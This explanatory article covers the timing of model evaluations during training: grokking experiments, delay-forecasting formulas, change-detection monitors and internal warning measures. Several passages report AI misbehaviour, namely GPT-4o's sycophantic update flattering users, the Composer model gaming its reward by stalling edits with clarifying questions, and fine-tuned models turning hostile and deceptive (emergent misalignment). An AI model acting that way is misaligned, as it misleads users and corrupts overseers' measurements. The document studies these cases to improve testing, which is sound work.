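# When to evaluate a model whose generalization may still be changing

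## Why a test result can go out of date during training

Developers test an AI model to find out how it will behave on inputs it was not trained on. Each test covers only one version of the model, and training keeps producing new ones. Later versions may handle unfamiliar inputs differently, even after the scores that developers watch have stopped changing. Developers therefore have to decide when to test, and which version to test, so that the result still holds for the model people will use. The clearest examples of such changes come from very small neural networks, and it is an open question how closely large commercial models resemble them.

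### Training, checkpoints and held-out performance

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error (the "loss") and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A run can take thousands or millions of steps. Developers occasionally save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint or, by some developers, a "snapshot". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the word "snapshot" and reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

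A network with enough weights can memorize the answers to its training examples, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them to measure held-out performance (also called "validation" or "test" performance). When the training score keeps improving but held-out performance stalls or gets worse, the network is overfitting. Developers often end the run at about that point, which is called early stopping.

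Large language models are trained in several stages, all of which change the weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a reward signal rates them, and the updates make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this sequence for ChatGPT. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) points out that these stages also make held-out performance harder to define, because the model trains on predicting text but people judge it on mathematics, code and questions, so the training and test curves no longer measure the same thing.

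### The original grokking experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known task was division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which leaves remainder 1. The full table has 9,312 equations (97 numerators times 96 divisors, because division by zero is undefined), and the researchers trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on a random half of them. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so it could learn what 49 meant only from the equations containing 49.

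Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half of the table hardly moved until step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to catch up. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, and until then the run looked like ordinary overfitting. The researchers called the late rise in accuracy "grokking". A plainer name is delayed generalization, which means that held-out performance rises long after the model has fitted its training data.

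The researchers set up this run to make the gap large by leaving out weight decay, a standard setting that keeps the weights small and that had sped up generalization in their other experiments. Gaps like this were typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize, and more data brought the two curves closer together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95 percent of the table. Most of these experiments ended at 100,000 steps, so they don't show what a run ten times longer would have produced.

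Grokking this stark is unusual, and Liu, Kitouni and colleagues call it "rare albeit striking" in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), test curves usually follow training curves closely in large-scale training, and researchers who produced grokking on other kinds of data did so by starting the network with greatly inflated weights. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of delayed generalization for grammar in small models, and Li and colleagues found some in a model with seven billion weights, but neither study shows a whole model staying at chance and then jumping to perfect performance.

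### A frozen checkpoint does not change

A checkpoint is a file of numbers that stay the same unless someone trains it further. If Power and colleagues reloaded their network from step 1,000 today, it would fail on the held-out equations just as it did then. A frozen model can still surprise people, because its answers may be partly random and a new prompt or tool may bring out behavior that no test covered. But these limits of the test were already there when it was run, and further training did not cause them.

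A test result from one checkpoint may not hold at a later one. Liu and colleagues show a run on modular addition in which the network had 100 percent accuracy on the training data at both 1,000 and 20,000 steps, while its accuracy on held-out data rose from 10 percent to 100 percent. Anyone who watched only the training score would have missed this change, and anyone who used the held-out result from step 1,000 to judge the network at step 20,000 would have been badly wrong.

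Large models also change between snapshots, so an early test result can make the final model look better or worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a team spent 24 hours running roughly a dozen light assessments on an early snapshot before staff could use it in their coding tools. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning aims at odds with the developer's. The most concerning behavior was discovered later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic says the tests missed it largely because they did not push the model hard enough in very long working sessions, so this is weak evidence that the model changed after the tests. However, nearly all the serious incidents involved earlier versions. Anthropic adjusted the training in response and believes the final model is greatly improved, so anyone who judged it by the early incidents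 would have been too pessimistic.

Deciding whether to stop a run is harder, because it depends on checkpoints that do not exist yet. At step 10,000 of the division experiment, a perfect set of tests would have shown that the network had memorised its half of the table and could do almost nothing else, but not whether another 990,000 steps were worth running. The network trained on the cubic formula also memorised its training equations, but it did not go on to generalise.

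Training can also continue after a model is released. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after launch, each with new training. The company behind the coding tool Cursor updated its model Composer much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes collecting users' reactions to the current checkpoint, retraining on them and releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. The company runs a set of automated tests on each new version before releasing it. Without new tests, it is easy to keep applying old results to a changed model, because the product's name stays the same when the weights change.

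### Too early, too late, or on the wrong checkpoint

Suppose a team trains a network for 90,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 5,000.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Training accuracy reaches 100 percent; held-out accuracy stays near chance |
| 40,000 | The team runs its complete set of tests |
| 45,000 | A measurement of the network's internals passes a warning level |
| 60,000 | Held-out accuracy starts to climb |
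| 70,000 | An automatic check on held-out accuracy raises an alarm |
| 90,000 | Training ends and the team releases the last checkpoint |

The team tested the model too early, at step 40,000. The results were accurate and would have been a fair basis for releasing that checkpoint, but they did not show the ability that appeared after step 60,000. If the team had instead waited until two weeks after release, it would have tested the right model too late, because people would already have been relying on it.

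The team could also test a different checkpoint from the one it releases. For example, it might test the checkpoint from step 90,000 but release the one from step 50,000 because people in a small trial preferred its style. If the model learned to refuse dangerous requests in unfamiliar wording only after step 60,000, the test results will include refusals that the released model will not make.

The terms statisticians use for detecting a change in a stream of measurements fit this case well. The change point is when the process producing the measurements changes, here step 60,000. A monitor is a rule for deciding, from measurements at successive checkpoints, whether to raise an alarm. The detection delay is the interval between the change and the alarm, here 10,000 steps, since the alarm came at step 70,000. An alarm from the same monitor at step 30,000 would have been a false alarm, which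 *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines as declaring a change before it has occurred.

The alarm at step 45,000 also came before the change, but it was not a mistake, because the team was using that internal measurement to forecast. Its lead time, the interval between an early alarm and the visible change it predicts, was 15,000 steps. When a monitor is used to forecast, an alarm is false if no change is coming. The team has to decide in advance how long to wait before calling an alarm false, because otherwise anyone can defend any alarm by asking for more training.

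A monitor set to react faster to a change will also raise more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of noisy numbers whose average shifts at the 500th measurement by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, far too little to see by eye. A monitor called CUSUM, which adds up evidence from one measurement to the next, raised its alarm 60 measurements after the shift. Halving its threshold would have made it react sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at measurement 112. A delay of 60 measurements is short for a sensor that reports many times a second, but Li and colleagues worked with ten checkpoints from an entire pretraining run. Larger shifts take fewer measurements to detect, but a monitor of training will often have very few.

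Real changes are also harder to date than "step 60,000" suggests. In the division experiment, held-out accuracy began to rise around step 100,000 and matched training accuracy near step one million, and either could reasonably be called the date of the change. Researchers usually pick a threshold. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay from the first epoch (one pass through the training data) with 99 percent training accuracy to the first with 98 percent validation accuracy. This works well for comparing runs, but it dates the change by its end, so a monitor that only noticed a rise already under way would be credited with advance warning. Checkpoint spacing also limits precision. Muckatira and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so they could not date a transition more finely than that.

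### What a late change may be

In the grokking experiments, a new ability appears late in training, and the researchers welcomed it. If the new ability were a dangerous skill, it would worry an evaluator who had tested for that skill at step 40,000 and found none, because the test result would no longer hold.

An ability can also disappear. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated two standard grokking experiments and kept training far past the usual end. In one, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits from a limited set of images. Its test accuracy rose sharply after about 100,000 steps, peaked near a million, and then fell to about one half as training continued towards ten million. Its training accuracy stayed perfect throughout. In the other, a transformer trained on modular addition, test accuracy also collapsed. Weight decay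 reduced the drop in the digit network, and few developers would train a network for so long past its peak, so the result doesn't predict what will happen in ordinary runs. It does show that a model that does well on a test late in training can still do worse on it later.

A network's internal representations can keep changing after its accuracy has settled. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked how many independent directions small networks used to represent their input symbols. On modular arithmetic, this number kept shrinking for tens of thousands of steps after the networks had generalized. At the moment of grokking, it was three to five times its final value in a simple network and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer. Researchers who study a network's internals at the transition to learn what kind of solution it has found may be describing something that later checkpoints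 no longer contain.

Finally, a model's behavior can change while its abilities barely change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had tested the same checkpoint it released, but it had no pre-release test for flattery, and it overrode a few expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. The likely cause was a combination of changes to the training rather than grokking. These changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

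Composer's behavior changed in a similar way. Its reward depended partly on its edits to users' code, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed because they were tracking that share across checkpoints, and they changed the reward to stop the decline.

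## Judging whether a late change is likely and when

A team can test only a few of its model's checkpoints, so before the run starts it needs a rough idea of whether a late change is likely and whether to look for it after two thousand steps or two hundred thousand. For small networks trained on arithmetic, several formulas published in 2026 usually predict when the change will happen to within a factor of two. These formulas were published without tests on large language models, for which the evidence comes from a few studies that tracked models across checkpoints.

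### Why a memorizing network can go on to generalize

A network can fit the same training examples in more than one way. If it is learning modular addition, it can store the answers one by one or compute them from a few repeating waves, much as the position of a clock's hour hand gives the remainder after dividing by twelve. Both solutions get every training example right, but storing thousands of separate answers takes much larger weights than computing them.

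Weight decay makes that difference matter. At each step, the optimizer updates the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. It also multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the multiplier is 0.999, and a weight subject only to decay would shrink to 37 percent of its size in 1,000 steps. Early in training, errors on the training examples drive most of the change in the weights. Once the network has memorized the examples, those errors almost vanish, but the shrinking continues. The weights drift toward smaller solutions that still fit the training data, and held-out accuracy rises when they reach one that generalizes.

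Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, measured this in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. In ten runs from different random starting weights, the network usually memorized the half of the addition table it was trained on by step 800 and generalized around step 1,840. The squared norm of the weights (the sum of their squares) fell almost exactly exponentially, from about 3,700 at memorization to about 300 after generalization.

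### Turning the mechanism into a forecast

Call the squared norm M when the network has memorized its data and G once it generalizes. If the norm shrinks by a fraction γ at each step, simple algebra gives the time it takes to get from one to the other:

delay ≈ ln(M / G) / γ

Truong and colleagues call this the norm-separation delay law and prove it, up to a constant factor, for a simplified kind of training. With the simplest optimizer, γ equals ηλ. With AdamW, the standard optimizer in these experiments, they measured a rate about 1.4 times as high. Because of the logarithm, the starting size of the weights matters less than how fast they shrink. At γ = 0.0014, doubling M adds only about 500 steps.

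In the ten runs on addition, the formula gave an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the actual average was 1,000. The researchers then varied the weight decay. Every network generalized between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, on average at step 12,700 with λ = 0.1 and at step 2,100 with λ = 1. At λ = 2, only three of ten did, after more than 40,000 steps. At λ = 5, none did, because such strong decay keeps the network from building up the large weights it needs to memorize.

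At λ = 0.01, none of the ten networks generalized within 15,000 steps either. The paper attributes this to the lack of a gap between M and G, but its own measurements suggest that the runs may simply have ended too early. The squared norm in those runs had fallen by 19 percent, about what a rate of 1.4ηλ would produce in that time. At that rate, it would have needed roughly 140,000 steps to reach the level of the networks that generalized at λ = 0.1. A flat test score at step 15,000 would therefore have been poor evidence that the network had settled.

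A team can also apply the law during a run. The team waits until training accuracy reaches 99 percent, records M, tracks the norm for about 100 more steps, and fits a curve to estimate γ and G. Over 60 runs, the forecasts were off by 34.6 percent on average. In 57 of those runs, the forecast predicted too long a delay, which is the safer error for a team deciding when to stop. The researchers recommend training for 1.5 times the predicted delay before giving up.

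All 60 runs used the same task and settings, though, and on modular multiplication the formula underestimates the delay instead. With the norms and shrinking rate that the paper reports for modulus 97, it gives a delay of about 2,050 steps, but the networks took 3,320. A team that allowed 1.5 times the forecast would have stopped the average run shortly before it generalized.

### Testing the cause

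A network may generalize well before its weights have finished shrinking. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, therefore revised their formula to give the time at which the squared norm first falls to a critical value C:

delay ≈ ln(M / C) / (2κηλ)

Here κ is a correction for AdamW, about 0.25 for their one-layer transformer. With η = 0.001, λ = 1, M near 11,900 and C near 2,500, which are close to the values in their main experiment, the forecast is about 3,100 steps. (The shrinking rate in this formula is only about a third of the one in their earlier paper, because they fitted the curve differently, so nobody should take the rate from one paper and the threshold from the other.)

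With κ and C taken from a single combination of settings, the formula predicted the delays in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays with an average error of 17.7 percent. Those delays differed by a factor of 41. Repeated runs with identical settings already vary by about 20 percent, so there was little room for improvement. Over a wider set of 46 runs, which included another architecture and other moduli, the average error was 23.3 percent, but at modulus 53 it reached 67 percent. Because κ and C come from runs that have already generalized, the formula cannot predict when the first transition of its kind will happen.

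A formula can fit well for the wrong reason, so the researchers also intervened in training at the moment of memorization. They held the norm fixed in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others, and none of the six generalized. All three runs they left alone generalized.

In three more runs, they multiplied every weight by 0.9. If the norm alone determined when the network generalized, this should have shortened the delay by about 400 steps, but the median delay grew by 80. Their explanation is that the weights also have to change direction. Treated as a single vector, the weights of the networks that generalized had turned about 47 degrees from their position at memorization. In the six blocked runs, the vector stopped turning near 12 degrees. Three runs are too few to settle how much the direction matters, but the blocked runs are good evidence that the norm had to shrink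 for this network to generalize.

A model can generalize late without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their best-known division run, and the network still generalized after nearly a million steps. A team that trains with little or no weight decay should not rule out a late change, but should expect any change to take longer.

### What halving the weight decay or doubling the data does

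Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found similar shrinkage in a different kind of network, one without attention layers. In 14 runs with a real delay, the norm was always lower at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42. This is close to the ratio of about 0.46 given by the critical value in the first-passage formula, which comes from a separate project. The 0.46 is calculated by taking a square root, because that formula uses the squared norm.

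Kataria's main result needs no measurement from inside the network. The study covered 384 combinations of network width H, share of the table used for training D, learning rate η and weight decay λ, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Each combination got one run of up to 150,000 steps. Twenty-eight runs broke down numerically, and 297 of the other 356 generalized. For those 297, the step at which test accuracy first passed 95 percent roughly followed a power law:

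onset ∝ H^−0.27 × D^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

The fit accounts for about 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the onset time (R-squared = 0.732). A network that generalizes at step 10,000 can illustrate what the exponents mean if we change one factor at a time.

| Change | Multiply the onset by | New onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the weight decay | 1.56 | 15,600 |
| Halve the learning rate | 1.41 | 14,100 |
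| Double the width | 0.83 | 8,300 |
| Double the training data | 0.24 | 2,400 |
| Halve the weight decay and double the data | 0.38 | 3,800 |

These figures are less exact than they look. Kataria tested a fuller version of the formula by leaving out all the runs at one value of a setting and forecasting them from the rest. For weight decay, half the forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and one in ten by more than 3.4. With errors of that size, the true value for the table's 15,600 would fall between about 10,300 and 23,600 half the time, and outside the range from 4,600 to 52,000 one time in ten. Halving the weight decay moves the onset by about as much as the formula's usual error, while doubling the data moves it by much more.

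The weight-decay exponent is probably too small as well. At λ = 0.1, more than 40 percent of the networks had not generalized when their runs ended. The power-law fit excludes them, so it omits the slowest cases where decay is weakest. The other studies found a stronger effect. In the norm-separation experiments, onset came six times later with a tenth of the weight decay, or about 1.7 times later for each halving. The first-passage paper's exponent of 1.26 implies 2.4 times later for each halving, though it applies to the delay after memorization, whereas Kataria counts from the start of training. For planning, a fair guess is that each halving of weight decay makes onset 1.5 to 2.5 times later.

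In these experiments, every equation in the table follows from the same rule, so each new one adds evidence about that rule. Doubling the amount of internet text doesn't double the evidence about any one rule, and these experiments give no reason to expect it to make a language model generalize four times sooner.

The limits on weight decay also do not carry over from one network to another. Kataria found that nearly all networks generalized at λ = 1 and above, including those at λ = 3. In the norm-separation experiments on transformers, λ = 2 was enough to stop most networks from generalizing. Kataria conjectures that below about λ = 1 memorization is stable, however long training continues. Runs of 150,000 steps cannot show that, and many networks below that value did generalize.

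### When to expect no delay

All these forecasts depend on the network memorizing first, and some networks don't. For each size of transformer, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* compares the time taken to learn modular division with the time taken to memorize an equally large set of random answers. Small models learned the rule faster than they memorized the random answers, and their held-out accuracy rose along with their training accuracy. Held-out accuracy began to lag consistently at roughly the size where memorizing became faster.

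Larger models memorize faster because the same data fill less of their capacity. By the paper's fitted formula, a model needs about 37 passes to memorize random data that would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 if the data would fill half. For very large tables, at moduli 197 and 199, no model size in the study produced a delay in all ten runs. Before a long run, a team with a small, well-defined task could make the same comparison by training once on the real answers and once on shuffled ones.

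The norm can also hint at whether a delayed change is likely. Truong and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, where the answer depends on three bits hidden among twenty or more. In all 15 runs, held-out accuracy rose with training accuracy or slightly before it, and the weights ended up larger than they had been at memorization. There was no delay because the networks had no large memorized solution to shrink away from. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest that a delayed change is unlikely if M is less than twice the estimated G.

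### Language-model pretraining

These formulas can't be used to predict when a late change will happen in a language model from its learning rate and weight decay. They assume a long period in which training errors are close to zero and weight decay causes most of the change in the weights. A language model has no such period, because it usually sees most of its text only once and goes on making errors until the end of pretraining. Evidence for late changes in language models therefore has to come from observing those changes.

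Li and colleagues have the most direct evidence, from their ten checkpoints of the open model OLMoE. They counted a passage of training text as memorized from the step when its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and specialist knowledge.

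The model memorized some passages by step 125,000 and others after step 600,000. Test scores usually began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized a good deal of text in the same field, and mathematics and code required much more of it than commonsense questions did. The researchers matched groups of training passages with the test questions most similar to them. In mathematics, the wait before the model answered the matching questions correctly was longer for groups it memorized later. So a large model may have no single change point, and it may still be improving on one kind of question after it has stopped improving on another.

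The study mainly covered test questions that the model answered consistently by the end of training, which excludes any it never learned. It also matched passages to questions by text similarity, so the lag shows that the model began answering similar questions correctly after memorizing the passages, but not that the memorization caused this.

Li and colleagues also measured how OLMoE routes text internally. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. The sequence of choices from layer to layer is the text's pathway. One measure counts the edits needed to turn one passage's pathway into another's, and the other captures how smoothly a single pathway runs from each layer to the next. After the loss on a passage had settled, pathways for different passages became more alike and individual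 pathways became smoother, although pathways grew more varied in the final layer.

In all four fields, both measures correlated strongly with test accuracy, at −0.93 to −0.98 for the differences between pathways and 0.92 to 0.99 for smoothness. The correlation for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. But these figures come from at most ten checkpoints, all after accuracy had begun its steady rise, and almost anything that moves steadily in one direction over that period will correlate with accuracy. The result supports the idea that the model was still reorganizing after its loss had settled, but it doesn't show that the pathways could have been used to predict when the rise would start.

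### A disputed example and a late collapse

One of the best-known examples of grokking outside arithmetic involves MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark reported that a network trained on a small sample of these images fitted them quickly but recognized new ones only much later. If a task this ordinary produces long delays, developers have more reason to expect them on other tasks.

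Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, argue that the training recipe caused this delay. They split a network into an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer that turns the representation into an answer. At each checkpoint they froze the encoder and trained a fresh readout on top of it. If the fresh readout does much better than the network's own, the encoder already holds useful information that the network isn't using.

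On modular addition and other standard grokking tasks, they found that the representation improved slowly from early on, while the readout fit the training examples sooner. On MNIST, the unusual training setup first made the representation worse, and the readout was badly matched to it. Much of the late improvement was therefore a recovery from early damage. Testing the network midway through training would still have given a result that soon went out of date. But the example is weak evidence about how often normally trained networks improve late, so a team shouldn't raise its estimate much.

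A late change can also make a model worse. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin found a late collapse in test accuracy on the same digits, which they call anti-grokking. The size of the weights tracked the earlier stages but did not distinguish a network that generalized well from one that had collapsed, so the delay laws can't be used to predict when the collapse will happen. They propose another measure of the weights as a warning sign. The risk is mainly for runs that continue long after the test score has leveled off.

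### Abrupt changes of conduct during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on one task can change how it behaves far outside that task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If it sets in at a definite point during fine-tuning, a test before that point will miss it.

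Two studies from 2025 identified when a model's alignment changed during fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a very small add-on to a language model and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior, with a matching turn in the direction of the add-on's weights. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch broke the change in behavior into parts and found that alignment made up only about 3 percent of the total shift and got worse last, after changes in style and persona.

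Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the sharp transition. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Every 25 steps they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model grade them. Misaligned answers jumped as soon as the risky training began. The direction of the add-on's weights also turned sharply around step 200, but this did not coincide with the change in behavior, so it would have been a misleading signal of when that change happened. The pattern also did not return in later phases.

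Their experiment also shows how easily the data can create a false transition. At first, training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and retraining on risky advice made the model misaligned again. They worked mainly with one model and one dataset, so this does not refute the earlier result in general, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single internal signal.

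Schreiber and Goldstein covered far more models: GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each open model twice on insecure code, for about 40 steps each time, and saved eight checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint the model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment. They compared every score with that of a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

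Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in one run. In these seven runs, the model had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, for example, the model had learned 93 percent of the task at step 8 while its alignment score was still close to the control copy's, and then the score dropped sharply.

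"Late" here means late in learning the task. Step 8 is only a fifth of the way through the run, and the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 across the seven cases. The method also tends to place the change too late, because it counted a checkpoint as safe if its score did not differ significantly from the control's, and that test could easily miss a small early shift.

When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, the order changed, and all 12 models became misaligned when they had learned only about 39 percent of the task. Bad medical advice is already close to the harmful conduct that the test measures, so there was little room for a gap between learning the task and misbehaving more widely. Seven of the models also did worse on a separate test of truthfulness, but usually much later. Two kinds of conduct can therefore change at different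 times in the same run, and a test for one may miss the other.

Model size and the subject of the training data thus give a team some idea of what to expect before fine-tuning starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made more specific predictions. Before any narrow fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, and from this they could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. They also tried different learning schedules, looking for a run that fitted the narrow data just as well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. The last few percent of the task may therefore be hard to learn without the misalignment, which is a reason not to read too much into the 93 percent.

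A change in generalization is delayed if it comes after the model has nearly finished learning its training task, and sudden if it takes only a few steps, whenever it comes. People often confuse the two because the most famous grokking curves look both late and steep.

| Change | Delayed? | Sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization in modular arithmetic | Yes, often by thousands of steps | Sometimes; in the original division run it took hundreds of thousands of steps |
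| Test gains in OLMoE pretraining | Yes, by different amounts for different material | Ten checkpoints are too few to tell |
| Collapse on handwritten digits | Yes, by millions of steps | No |
| Misalignment from insecure code | Yes, in most of the affected runs | Yes, in the clearest case |
| Misalignment from medical advice | No | Not established |
| Misalignment from financial advice | No | Yes |

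If the change is delayed, a team can wait for the training score to level off before watching the model closely. With the medical and financial advice, most of the harm would have occurred by then, so the checks have to begin in the first steps of fine-tuning.

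## Choosing what to measure

A monitor can detect only changes that affect what it measures. The most direct measurement is a test of the behavior itself on held-out examples. Researchers have also proposed several internal measurements that might change before the behavior does. Nearly all the evidence for these comes from small networks on artificial tasks, and few of the studies checked whether the measurements also shift when the behavior is not about to change.

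### Held-out accuracy and graded scores

Accuracy counts a question as correct if the model ranks the right answer first, however narrowly, and as wrong otherwise. A graded score, such as the probability the model assigned to the right answer, records how close the model came.

| Checkpoint | Probability of right answer | Probability of strongest wrong answer | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
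| 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 | Fail |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.61 | Fail |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.92 | Fail |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Pass |

The probability of the right answer rose eightfold before the pass-or-fail score moved. The score lags further behind when answers have many parts. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60 percent of the time, independently, completes the whole answer in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds in 35 percent. Scoring only whole answers therefore makes steady improvement on the steps look like a sudden jump.

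The loss in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so it gives great weight to confident mistakes. If that probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, the loss on the question rises by 4.6, although the model already had almost no chance of getting it right. A few such questions can hide progress on the rest. In the original division experiment, the held-out loss kept rising until accuracy began to improve, so it gave no early sign of the improvement. It is safer to track the average probability of the right answer as well.

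Graded scores also keep changing after accuracy levels off. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained small networks on addition modulo 97 and measured the margin between the right output and the strongest wrong one. In their simpler network, test accuracy reached 95 percent around step 12,600, and the median margin then more than quadrupled by step 20,000. The earlier checkpoint would score almost as well as the later one on an ordinary test, but a much smaller disturbance would change its answers.

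For a language model that writes free-form answers, a team can get a graded score by asking each question many times, as Rao and colleagues did. If harmful answers rise from 2 in 50 to 6 in 50, the model may be changing even though its typical answer is still harmless.

An early rise in a graded score may not show when the larger change will come. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting weights, and each abruptly learned to copy repeated sequences. A graded copying score began to rise before the jump, but this early rise was almost uncorrelated with when the jump came (correlation of −0.03).

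### The weight norm

The weight norm takes the least compute of any internal measurement. It needs no data, and *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) reports experiments in which computing it took about a tenth as long as one training step.

A simple threshold on the norm often gives no early warning of generalization, although the delay laws suggest that a falling norm should. Golwala raised an alarm when the norm dropped below 75 percent of its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm always came after test accuracy had reached 95 percent, by 450 steps on average. In a single run on a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the alarm came 12,600 steps before the network generalized. A fixed percentage drop therefore has no constant relation to when a network generalizes. The delay laws do better because they use how fast the norm falls and the level at which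 similar networks generalized. Kataria likewise found that the norm at memorization had almost no correlation (0.06) with the time of generalization, but that networks whose norms fell faster generalized sooner.

The norm doesn't always fall, either. *When Data Falls Short*, a 2025 paper on grokking with little data, reports that the norm rose continuously in networks that were trained without weight decay but still generalized. These networks were unusual because they learned from the outputs of another network that had already generalized. But *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) also reports growing norms in many cases without weight decay, and Prakash and Martin saw the same in their digit network. It is reasonable to watch for a falling norm only if the training recipe includes enough weight decay to cause it.

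### Oscillations in the early training loss

A proposal from 2023 needs nothing but the training loss. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, noticed that the loss often oscillated early in runs that later generalized. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Record the training loss over the first 400 steps.
2. Filter out its slow trend, leaving only the oscillations.
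3. Use a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies, and add up the energy of the waves.

The total energy is the sum of the squared deviations from the trend, so a loss that swings by 0.2 has four times the energy of one that swings by 0.1.

The researchers trained transformers on modular addition and on combining permutations, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They compared each combination's early energy with its validation accuracy at step 10,000 and found similar patterns. One of their networks memorized its data before step 300 and generalized around step 7,000, so a reliable forecast at step 400 would have been very useful. But the method forecasts only whether a network will generalize, not when.

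The comparison included runs that failed to generalize, but those runs also used different settings. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the chance of generalizing, so the team may learn little from the energy that it doesn't already know from the settings. A better test would vary only the random starting weights and check whether the energy still separates the runs that generalize from those that don't.

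### Variance under dropout

Dropout switches off a randomly chosen share of a network's neurons, usually during training. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, instead applied it to frozen checkpoints as a test. They switched off 30 percent of the neurons, measured test accuracy, repeated this 100 times with different random choices, and calculated the variance of the 100 accuracies.

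Salah and Yevick tested a variance measure on one small network learning addition modulo 53. The variance stayed near zero while the network memorized, rose sharply as it began to generalize, peaked during the transition and fell back to near zero. They call the rise a precursor, but they give no lead time and did not test the measure on a network that never generalized.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If the average accuracy is m, the variance cannot exceed m(1 − m). At an average accuracy of 1 percent, the variance is at most 0.0099, however fragile the network is. The variance therefore can't rise far until the network gets some held-out answers right, and by then a graded score would probably have moved too.

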